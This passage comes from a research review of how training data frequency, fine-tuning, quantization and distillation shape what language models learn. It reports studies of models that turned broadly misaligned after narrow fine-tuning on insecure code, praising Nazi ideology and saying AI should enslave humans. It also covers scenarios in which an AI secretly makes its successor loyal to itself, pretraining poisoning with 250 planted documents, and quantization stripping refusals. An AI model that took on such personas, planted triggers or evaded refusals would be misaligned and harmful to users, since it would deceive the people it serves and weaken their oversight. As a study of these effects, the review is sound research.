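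Ji and colleagues' theorem doesn't predict this difference, because it depends on the size of the alignment data, not its variety. The shallow account fits better, since with a single stock sentence, all of the refusal's probability is on one opening. However, the varied answers also contained more information about the requests, like the reasons in Kim and Kim's experiment, and this may have strengthened the refusals in other ways. Huang, Chen and Dong could not directly measure the forces in their theory in models of this size, so the experiment supports only the theory's general pattern.

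They also checked whether a model that behaves as it did before alignment has returned to its earlier state. They trained Gemma 2 2B on safe answers, then reversed the training until the model's safety score matched its starting level. Before this training, the average loss on the safe answers was 1.38 nats per token. After the reversal it was still lower, at 1.15 for a model first trained on safe answers for 128 steps and 1.04 for one trained for 1,024. Models with longer safety training also relearned safe behaviour faster.

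So the alignment data had left a trace that the safety score didn't capture. Ji and colleagues measure elasticity by how well a model compresses each dataset, and by that measure the model had not fully returned to its state before alignment. Another language model had written the safe answers, so Gemma may have retained their style but not the ability to tell when to refuse. That could also explain the faster relearning, because a model that has retained the style has less left to learn.

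Experiments that change the pretraining data give mixed support to the idea that pretraining exerts a lasting pull on a model's behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that models pretrained with extra stories of well-behaved AI systems remained better behaved after identical post-training. But models pretrained with extra stories of badly behaved AI systems ended up better behaved than the baseline, and a simple pull towards pretraining would have made them worse.

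## When can a small amount of data change behaviour broadly?

Frequency alone does not decide what a model learns. In experiments since 2025, a few hundred documents among billions have affected a model's behaviour, and training on one kind of bad answer has also changed other kinds of answers.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in pretraining data to teach models a narrow, unwanted response. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and their datasets from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. At every size, 250 documents had a similar effect, even though their concentration fell from about 42 per billion tokens in the smallest dataset to about one per billion in the largest. The researchers found the same pattern when they planted examples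 in fine-tuning data.

This rules out the idea that a behaviour needs a fixed share of the training data, and fits better with a threshold frequency that falls as models grow. The largest model had about 22 times as many parameters as the smallest, so its threshold should be about 35 times lower (22^1.152), using the exponent Gu and colleagues measured. If the training data also grow 22-fold, the number of examples a model needs falls by only about a third. The comparison is rough because the exponent comes from experiments on random facts, but a nearly constant count is close to what such a threshold would give when models and datasets grow together.

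It is harder to explain why so few planted documents are enough. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of its 320,000 biographies even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. One difference is that all 250 planted documents trained the model to give the same response, whereas each biography had its own unrelated details.

### The short-description hypothesis

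The two-part code offers a way to make this precise. A learner shortens its total description of the data by adopting a behaviour B when

n × s > K(B | M).

Here n is the number of examples of the behaviour B, and s is the average number of bits that B saves per example. K(B | M) is the length of the shortest description of B for a model M, when the description can refer to anything M already represents. The formula doesn't include the size of the rest of the dataset.

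Suppose a model has to reply in French whenever a message contains a certain made-up word. If the model already knows French, it needs to store only the word and an instruction to switch languages, which might take 50 bits. If this saves 20 bits per example, three examples are enough to justify storing them. A model that knows no French would also have to store the grammar and vocabulary, and three examples would justify storing almost none of that. Real training needs many more examples than the inequality implies, because each one changes the parameters only slightly. The inequality also ignores competition for capacity.

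The short-description hypothesis is that a model needs little data to learn a behaviour that can be described briefly in terms of what the model already represents, such as a familiar character or a distinctive trigger. A distinctive trigger may also help the behaviour survive later training, which seems to interfere less with rare wording.

The hypothesis also has a consequence for breadth. The shortest description that fits the examples may cover situations that the examples never mention.

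### Narrow faults with broad effects

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, which the team first reported in 2025 and named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests. But in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code, it also praised Nazi ideology, gave violent advice and wrote that AI systems should enslave humans.

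The researchers measured this by asking eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and having another model judge the answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The rate also depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the original experiment found only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions.

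Betley and colleagues compared these models with three other kinds. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not show the same broad change. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code and changed only the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class about security. These models did not become comparably misaligned either, so the researchers suggest that the difference comes from the intent the answers imply. Someone who hides flaws in code that another person will use may be malicious, but supplying the same code as an example for a class is helpful.

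The researchers also fine-tuned models on 14,927 number sequences produced by a model that was instructed to be evil. They removed that instruction from the training data. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Fine-tuning on them also caused misalignment, mostly when the test questions had a format similar to the training data. Sequences from a model instructed to be helpful, or given no instruction, caused almost no misalignment.

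Pretrained models without any post-training also became misaligned after training on insecure code. Post-training may still influence the effect, but it can't be the only cause.

### Why a character could be cheaper than a fault

The insecure-code data can be described narrowly, as "put hidden flaws in code, and answer everything else as before", or broadly, as "answer as a malicious person". Both descriptions fit the data equally well, because the data contain no questions about politics or health. If the model already represents malicious people so well that selecting one takes 10 bits, while the narrow rule takes 40, the broad description is 30 bits shorter. A developer could then add ordinary questions with good answers. If each answer takes 2 more bits to encode under the broad description than under the narrow one, 15 of them would cancel the 30-bit difference.

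Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on good examples can quickly reverse emergent misalignment. They started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After they trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, it gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. A similar amount of correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%, even though the harmful training data had nothing to do with health. After longer training, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the model given secure code. We would expect this if the health advice counts against the malicious character but leaves the habit of writing insecure code mostly intact.

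*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) separates the effect of the number of bad examples from the effect of how well the training data fit a bad character. The experiment fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical answers. Deleting a quarter of these answers lowered misalignment by 1.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Rewriting a quarter of them as correct advice lowered it by 9.0 points, even though the same number of bad answers remained. All the answers left after the deletion still fit a harmful adviser, but the rewritten answers did not.

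The simple comparison of 10 and 40 bits fits mixed datasets poorly, because a model can express two characters at different rates. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in datasets of 6,000, subtly wrong health advice caused mild misalignment when it made up 25% of the answers, while insecure code had to make up 75%.

### Evidence for a character the model already represents

If fine-tuning selects an existing character, the model should already contain some trace of it. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each active on relatively few texts. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and examined which of its 2.1 million features became more active after harmful fine-tuning.

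The feature with the strongest influence was most active on pretraining passages that quote morally dubious characters, so the researchers call it the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models suppressed those answers. Several other influential features concerned sarcasm and satirical bad advice. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model's answers still showed no misalignment in tests.

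In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned in many of the domains they tried. A reward is only a number, so it carries much less information than a written answer. The researchers infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. This inference comes close to stating the short-description hypothesis directly.

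Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a sample of a million web documents for text that activates similar features in four openly available models. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

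Nadaf extracted activation directions for a reckless character from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. The differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects, including code. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions had no effect. Adding the extracted directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

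Nadaf also found that a fixed number of bad examples did more damage when spread over four subjects than when drawn from one, even after allowing for the effect of variety itself. The short-description hypothesis predicts this because a narrow rule would have to list four kinds of fault, while the description of the reckless character would stay the same length.

However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow fault. That could mean the model learns the fault through the character, or that the intervention blocked too much. Nadaf's own runs on code did not reproduce the comparison with educational requests. Models trained on openly educational insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on unexplained insecure code.

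In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to search for a narrow solution, meaning a model that had learned the fault just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no convincing case, as one would expect if the narrow description is longer and so harder for training to reach. However, they tested only one dataset.

### How far the change spreads

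Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misalignment weakens with distance from the fine-tuning data, whereas a complete change of character should affect every topic. They collected 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and measured how far the original model's activations on each prompt were from its average for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts drew the most harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, and was close to zero in the models before fine-tuning. They calculated these correlations after averaging prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes noise, so distance would predict the answer to a single prompt less well.

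By contrast, a model that was simply instructed to be evil gave answers that were about as harmful for distant prompts as for close ones. Li and colleagues therefore reject the view that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character.

Format mattered as well as content. Rewriting harmful medical advice as code that returns the same advice made the broad effect much weaker. Across the models and datasets tested, such changes of format roughly halved it. In one OLMo model, training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice shifted the activations in similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

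These findings are evidence against the hypothesis that the model has a single evil character that any bad data will switch on. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which the model has several bad characters and learns a description that includes some of the context, such as "a reckless person giving advice". Wang and colleagues had already found that models trained on insecure code more often wrote about wanting control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations.

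Other results cast doubt on how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples at first seemed to restore alignment almost immediately, but most of this recovery depended on a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Part of the rapid recovery in other studies may have a similar cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers. It also notes that researchers still disagree about why the narrow training generalizes so broadly.

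The hypothesis is also circular if the only sign that a behaviour has a short description is that models learn it quickly. A fair test would measure the description's length first, for example as the length of the shortest prompt that makes the original model behave that way. Researchers could then teach several behaviours with the same number of examples and see whether those with shorter prompts need less training. None of these studies did this. Length also can't be the full explanation, because addition was harder for the OLMo models than comparison, even though both tasks rely on the same 525 bits of token values.

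### Text about how AI systems behave

If post-training selects from characters that pretraining has supplied, developers could improve the range of characters by changing how the pretraining data portray AI systems. Tice and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about 550 billion tokens. In each of their test questions, an AI system must choose between two actions. In one, it can make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The researchers generated articles, stories and lecture transcripts in which an AI system faces such a choice, and added enough of them to make up about 1% of the training text. They also tried adding them only in a final billion tokens of pretraining, where they made up half of the tokens.

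The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. Before post-training, the models had a short prompt identifying them as AI systems, and afterwards they had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Change to the pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 9% |
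| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 1% | 9% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AI added at the end | 74% | 43% |

Good examples throughout pretraining produced a gap of 36 percentage points, and 25 points remained after identical post-training on more than two million conversations. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the gap after post-training was 22 points. Average scores on ability benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points.

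Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. A model trained on almost no text about AI systems has no reason to predict that they will behave well. The examples added at the end made up less than 0.1% of the training text, but that was still about 700,000 documents, judging by their average length, so the result doesn't show that a few good stories would be enough.

The good examples also reduced misaligned choices before post-training from 40% to 6% on questions from a textbook for which the researchers had generated no documents. But the improvement may depend on how closely the documents resemble the test. When the team instead added classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, the models improved much less. Tice and colleagues suggest this could be because many of the tokens in fiction describe plot and scenery, or because models of this size can't generalize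 from everyday kindness to high-stakes decisions. All the questions had only two possible answers, and the researchers ran each training recipe once.

Good pretraining did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, all four models tested became misaligned, including the one pretrained on good examples. Such pretraining apparently doesn't make it much harder for fine-tuning to select a bad character.

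Harmless further training had less effect. After another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, the models mostly kept the alignment they had at the end of post-training. An early draft of the study reported a return towards pretraining behaviour, which would have supported elasticity, but the effect disappeared in a repeat test with much more data and a slightly different mixture.

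### When bad examples make correction easier

In the table's two rows for badly behaved AI systems, the effect of bad examples depended on when they were added. Adding them throughout pretraining left the model better behaved after post-training than making no change, but adding them only at the end left it worse behaved.

Tice and colleagues relate the improvement to two studies from 2025. Maini and colleagues, studying safety pretraining, found that some toxic content in the pretraining data can help a model represent harmful text and so make it safer. Kenneth Li and colleagues argued that early exposure to undesirable behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Both results count against the usual practice of filtering out as much toxic text as possible.

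Overlapping representations may explain this. If a model has seen little toxic text, its representation of toxicity may share directions with harmless things, such as slang or anger. Training against toxicity then disrupts those too, or leaves some of the toxicity in place. With more examples, the model can represent toxicity in a separate direction, which post-training can suppress more fully and with fewer side effects. In terms of the short-description hypothesis, an instruction to avoid toxicity is short only if the model already represents toxicity clearly.

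This account would also explain why timing matters, if bad examples late in pretraining strengthen the behaviour but leave the model little time to separate it from others. But the evidence for this is thin. The model given bad examples throughout pretraining became sharply better behaved early in the last tenth, although it was still receiving bad documents at the same rate, and Tice and colleagues could not explain the improvement.

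### Predicting which values will change

OLMo 3 7B is useful for testing whether developers can predict before training which values a dataset will strengthen or weaken, because its training data are public. The ranking of the values it expressed in its answers changed most during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and less during the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

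Researchers have tried to predict such changes by measuring how closely a dataset matches each value, using the model's activations, its gradients (which show how training on the data would change the model) or a general measure of text similarity. The predictions were mostly better than chance, but the results were inconclusive. Many values rose and fell with the model's overall tendency to refuse, so the methods may detect little besides that tendency. The methods also did not predict how large a change would be, and they failed on some datasets.

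Two results from these experiments bear on the frequency rule. Training on only the half of a dataset that agreed with its overall direction changed the model's values more than training on the full dataset. For a set of faulty code, textual similarity showed a match only with ordinary programming and did not predict the fall in safety-related values, while the model's activations predicted it moderately well. The effect of training data seems to depend partly on how the model represents it, which the text alone doesn't reveal.

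### Why short descriptions drop exceptions

A preference for short descriptions can also remove exceptions that developers want to preserve. Suppose they train a model to keep what people tell it confidential, except when someone's life is in danger. The rule "keep confidences" is shorter and gives the right answer in nearly every conversation.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a result from Bayesian statistics to argue that training can favour a simpler, less accurate solution of this kind. An ideal Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the parameters, based on how well it fits the data. For a group of similar settings, the negative logarithm of the total probability is, up to smaller terms and a constant shared by all the groups,

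n × L + λ × ln n.

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss, and λ measures how complex the solution is. Learning favours the solution with the lower total. The loss term grows faster with n than the complexity term does, so with enough data learning always favours the more accurate solution. With less data, it can favour a simpler solution that fits less well.

Suppose the confidentiality exception matters in one example in a thousand, and a model that ignores it loses 1 nat (about 1.4 bits) each time. The simple rule's average loss is then higher by 0.001. If the exception adds 5 to λ, the accurate rule wins only when

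n / ln n > 5 / 0.001 = 5,000,

which happens at about 54,500 examples, 55 of which involve the exception. If the exception is ten times rarer, the learner needs about 670,000 examples, but only 67 of them involve the exception. For this ideal learner, the number of relevant examples needed is

complexity added × ln n / loss per ignored example.

The number of examples needed depends on the dataset's size only through its logarithm, so it barely changes while their share of the data falls tenfold. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for planted documents. The number also depends directly on the exception's complexity, so an exception that adds 50 to λ instead of 5 would need more than ten times as many examples.

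Real training does not follow Bayesian statistics exactly, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the argument as a proof of concept. They cite one experiment where it seems to apply. Small transformers learning to fit straight-line relationships first approached a simple solution, then moved to a more complex one with lower loss. The simple solution generalized and the complex one relied on memorization, so simplicity is a problem only when training leaves out details that matter.

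The danger is greatest when the simple solution passes the usual tests. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that human values involve many contingent rules and edge cases, and that a model could follow a shortcut that matches them on most training examples. For example, a model that had learned only "keep confidences" would look well trained until someone told it about a planned attack and it kept the plan secret.

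A few hundred examples of a considerate assistant may be enough to select a considerate character, along with the many habits that such characters have in the pretraining data. If those characters usually break a confidence to save a life, the model needs little extra training to learn that exception. But a hospital's rule about which colleague to tell, and within how many hours, is not part of any familiar character, so the model has to learn it from examples of that rule.

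## What is lost when a model is shrunk or trained on another model's output?

Pretraining is the first round of lossy compression. Developers often compress the finished model again to make it cheaper to run, or use its output to train another model.

Pruning removes the parameters that seem to matter least, usually by setting them to zero. Some methods remove whole layers. Quantization keeps every parameter but stores it with fewer bits. For example, a 4-bit format that allows the sixteen values from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1 stores 0.137 as 0.1 and 0.162 as 0.2. Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model (the student) to imitate an existing one (the teacher). The student either learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token or trains on text that the teacher wrote.

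Pretraining weighs content by its frequency, but not all methods of shrinking a model do. Simple rounding changes a parameter by the same amount whether it helps with common grammar or an obscure fact. Other methods aim to preserve the model's outputs on a small sample of text, so they give less protection to content that the sample leaves out.

### Pruned image classifiers

Early evidence of uneven damage came from image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. Removing 90% of the parameters lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 categories changed by significantly more or less than the average, and a small group of categories accounted for much of the loss.

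On about a tenth of the test images, the pruned networks' most common label differed from that of the unpruned networks. These images were already hard for the unpruned networks, which labelled only 40% of them correctly. When 85 people examined a sample, they found that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the other images in each case. Pruning therefore changed the answers for both valid unusual examples and mislabelled ones, which a learner in Feldman's theory can't tell apart.

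Hooker and colleagues suggest that quantization does less uneven harm than pruning, because 8-bit storage significantly affected only 119 to 144 categories. But they compared it with very heavy pruning. Removing 30% of the parameters affected fewer categories than one of the 8-bit formats (68 versus 119), with the same overall accuracy (76.46%).

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) measured how compression affects different groups of people. They trained networks to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs, 0.85% of which showed blond men and 14% blond women. Removing 95% of the parameters lowered overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the networks wrongly labelled men as blond about 50% more often, and women 6% more often. The researchers conclude that compression sacrifices rare attributes to preserve overall performance.

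Their figures for the opposite error fit that conclusion less well. The unpruned networks already missed 63% of blond men and 19% of blond women, and pruning raised these rates to about 68% and about 27%. The rare group, blond men, had the higher error rate both before and after pruning, but the common group's rate rose more.

### Facts and general skills

Early studies of language models compared facts with more general abilities. For *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023), Jin, Clement and colleagues pruned six models with up to 33 billion parameters. Accuracy on factual questions fell by more than 5% of its original value once they had removed more than about 30% of the parameters. Tasks that relied on information in the prompt held up until they had removed 60% to 70%. One of these tasks required the model to use a made-up answer given in the prompt, even though it contradicted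 a real fact. The researchers saw the same contrast between models that had been trained at different sizes from the start.

The result fits the idea that models prioritise what is useful everywhere, since using earlier context helps a model predict almost any text. But Jin and colleagues compared facts with skills, not rare facts with common ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and that this capacity was unchanged by quantization to 8 bits but fell to 0.7 with quantization to 4 bits. The 4-bit model takes up half as much space as the 8-bit one but holds only about a third as much knowledge. An 8-bit model would therefore hold more facts than a 4-bit model with twice as many parameters, though their files would be the same size. They tested only one quantization program, and suggested that a good 4-bit model might need quantization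 during training.

### Does shrinking remove rare facts first?

If a second compression followed the same order as the first, the least popular facts should disappear soonest. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested this on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and 11 methods of pruning and quantization. They divided the questions in PopQA and a similar test by popularity and calculated

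retention = accuracy after compression / accuracy before compression.

Suppose accuracy falls from 50% to 40% on popular facts and from 20% to 18% on rare ones. The model still answers a larger share of the popular questions correctly, but it has kept 80% of its accuracy on them, compared with 90% on the rare ones.

Mild compression, such as 4-bit quantization, preserved popular and rare facts at similar rates. Stronger compression often made models lose a larger share of popular facts than of rare ones, but as long as a model still worked, it remained most accurate on popular facts. The damage also varied greatly between models. Removing a quarter of the layers cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on PopQA from 26.0% to 2.3%, while Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B still scored about 14%.

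One explanation is that most of the filtering happens during pretraining. A rare fact that a model gets right has passed that model's threshold frequency, and the model may have learned it unusually well. Some correct answers to questions about rare facts may also be guesses, such as inferring a nationality from a name, which a compressed model can still make. Wu and colleagues also found that compressed models often gave their new wrong answers with high confidence, so a user would have little warning that a fact had been lost.

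### Rare facts in 4-bit pretraining

When a model is quantized during pretraining, the rounding affects what it learns in the first place. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained the same small transformers with 16-bit and with 4-bit calculations. Their main 4-bit format was Nvidia's NVFP4. The training data contained biographies of invented people, who each appeared 1, 2, 4 or more times, up to 256. One version of the data contained only biographies. In the other, biographies of 20,000 people made up 7.2% of a billion tokens, and the rest was educational web text.

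The researchers then divided the number of exposures the 4-bit model needed to recall a given share of facts by the number the 16-bit model needed. A ratio of 1.5 means, for example, that the 4-bit model needed 60 exposures where the 16-bit model needed 40.

| | Biographies only | Mixed with web text |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in validation loss | 0.5% | 2% |
| Exposures needed, relative to 16-bit training | 1.32 | 1.52 |
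| The same, with both models tested at 16 bits | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| The same, at equal validation loss | 1.25 | 1.22 |

The third row shows that part of the gap comes from rounding while the model answers questions, and the rest comes from what it learned. The last row is less certain because some other recall tests gave results too close to 1 to rule out no difference.

The loss barely shows the gap because it weights each fact by its frequency. In the data with only biographies, half of the tokens that state facts are about people who appear 256 times, and both models recall those facts. On facts seen one to four times, the 4-bit model's loss was 0.67 to 0.85 nats higher. The average gap was 0.32 nats with every fact counted equally, but only 0.04 when weighted by frequency. The biographies' repeated sentence patterns dilute the gap further. In the other version of the data, the validation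 text came from the web and contained none of the biographies, so the loss couldn't directly measure how well the models had learned them.

The 4-bit model learned all facts more slowly. Early in training, it was furthest behind on facts with 256 exposures. It later caught up on those, and the largest gap moved to rarer facts. By the end of training on biographies alone, the two models differed by at most one percentage point on facts seen 32 times or more, but by 11 to 12 points on facts seen two to four times. The gap is largest for rare facts because training ends before the 4-bit model has caught up on them.

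### How rounding slows learning

Part of the delay comes from Adam, the standard procedure for updating parameters. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Rounding adds noise to the gradient, which raises the estimate and shrinks every step. If the noise has r times the mean square of the original gradient in every parameter, a model needs

√(1 + r)

times as many exposures, according to Lu and Zhang's simplified model. With r = 1, each exposure has only about 71% of its usual effect. Noise also makes each update less accurate, because more of its movement is random.

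To separate the effects of smaller steps and less accurate updates, the researchers fed artificial noise, twice the size of the 4-bit error, into different parts of the Adam optimizer during 16-bit training. The harm from smaller steps faded during training, but the harm from less accurate updates persisted and made up about two-thirds of the total at the end. Raising the learning rate to restore the step size did not help. Real 4-bit training also has errors that don't average out to zero, so the proportions may differ there.

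Remedies closed more of the gap in loss than in recall. On biographies, an adapted version of Nvidia's published training recipe closed 60% of the loss gap but removed only 42% of the extra exposures needed to learn facts, measured on a logarithmic scale. With web text it removed about an eighth of them, though that estimate is very uncertain. Switching to 16 bits for the last fifth of training did not restore facts seen earlier, and facts that first appeared after the switch still showed about half of the deficit. Lu and Zhang suggest showing the model fact-rich data more often, by about the same factor as learning is delayed.

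The experiments used models with fewer than 100 million parameters and simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on ordinary hardware. Nobody has measured whether the delay is larger or smaller in a commercial-size model. The result also concerns unrelated facts, so it may not apply to a rare refusal that follows from a general rule.

### When a drop in capacity is not forgetting

Some developers go further and train ternary models, in which most parameters can take only three values. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) trained such models on invented biographies and compared their capacity with that of 16-bit models of the same size. The ternary models kept 36% of the 16-bit capacity at 2.5 million parameters, but only 6% at 50 million. At 25 million parameters, their capacity was 11 times lower, while their perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was only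 1.6 times higher.

The larger ternary models first gained capacity and then lost most of it when the learning rate stayed too long in a harmful range. In 11 models with 25 million parameters that had collapsed this way, predictions of names, birth days and birth years were about as good as before. The whole increase in prediction loss came from the birth month, which the models had never learned to predict and now predicted with extreme, misplaced confidence. Capacity is calculated from the total loss, so a very large loss on one value can cancel out the contribution of values the model still recalls. A different learning-rate schedule raised capacity by a factor of 2.7 at 25 million parameters and 4.3 at 50 million.

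### Refusals after quantization

Quantization sometimes removes refusals without making a model's ordinary answers noticeably worse. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, a standard measure of answer quality stayed roughly level or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. The largest change was 57 points when another language model judged whether an answer was a refusal.

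Other models kept their refusals at the same number of bits. The 4-bit to 8-bit formats for llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, changed the judged refusal rate by less than three points in every model tested. Models that lost refusals tended to lose their stock refusal openings too, which fits the evidence that refusing depends largely on these openings. The internal direction associated with refusing barely changed in these models, so they may still have represented the requests as ones to refuse.

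Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in two ways and found changes in opposite directions. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and recorded whether the model continued it. In the other, the model began its own answer to prompts that people had designed to get around refusals.

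| Model | Change in harmful continuations | Change in compliance with designed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen 3 4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only the 6.2-point rise and the 10.3-point fall were significant. None of the models changed significantly with 8-bit storage, although individual answers often changed. The 4-bit Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not simply safer.

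Whether rounding made a model refuse more or less often depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors. Kaya shuffled the errors within small groups of parameters, or replaced them with random noise of the same size. The effects of these changes varied and averaged close to zero. If any disturbance of that size weakened refusals, these changes should have weakened them too. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error appeared to reverse the effect, and doubling the errors made it larger. At half the real error, Llama's ability to predict ordinary text was almost unchanged, but it already complied 5.8 points less often.

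This is weak evidence that the second compression removes refusals because they were rare in the training data. It also means that a developer can't tell what has happened to refusals from either the number of bits or the loss.

### Averages that hide changes in bias

Results on social bias are similarly mixed. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested four models under seven quantization settings. Toxic language often decreased, while stereotyped and unfair answers increased slightly, mostly under strong compression. On questions whose context did not settle the answer, Llama 3.1 8B's bias score rose from 3.8 to 7.0 with one 4-bit method and to 13.0 with 3 bits. Qwen 2.5 14B's score did not increase in either case. Strong compression also made the models less capable and lowered the share of useful answers, which may explain part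 of the fall in toxicity.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared individual answers from ten models and 50 quantized versions of them. On one test, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even though the average bias score did not change significantly. Bias also worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others, so the effects cancelled out.

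Answers that the original model had been very unsure about changed after quantization 10% to 20% of the time on most tests, while confident answers usually changed less than 2% of the time. This makes sense if quantization shifts probabilities slightly in all directions. A three-point shift can reverse a choice that the model made by 51 to 49, but not one that it made by 90 to 10. Any norm that a model follows only by a narrow margin is therefore at risk, whether the norm is rare or common. Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models.

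### From probabilities to samples

Distillation can preserve a rare answer or lose it, depending on what the student is trained on. Suppose a teacher gives three answers to a question with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. A student trained on the full probabilities gets information about the rarest answer every time the question appears. If the student is trained on 100 sampled answers instead, there is a 37% chance that none of them is the rarest one, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Even when the rare answer is in the training data, the student may lack the capacity to retain it. There is little evidence about how distillation affects values, though Marcuzzi and colleagues cite earlier work on small models in which it reduced toxicity and bias but made the models somewhat less capable.

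The risk of missing an answer accumulates when each new model learns only from the previous one's text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and so on. Later models increasingly produced text to which the original model assigned high probability, and they also introduced some errors of their own. The researchers call this model collapse. In its early stage, the tails of the distribution disappear. In its late stage, the output bears little resemblance to the original data. Performance degraded much less when they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation.

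Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't usually throw away all earlier data. They proved that in a simple statistical model, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last. If the datasets instead accumulate alongside the original data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-generation value. In their experiments, small language models got worse when the data was replaced but not when it accumulated.

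### How an item disappears by chance

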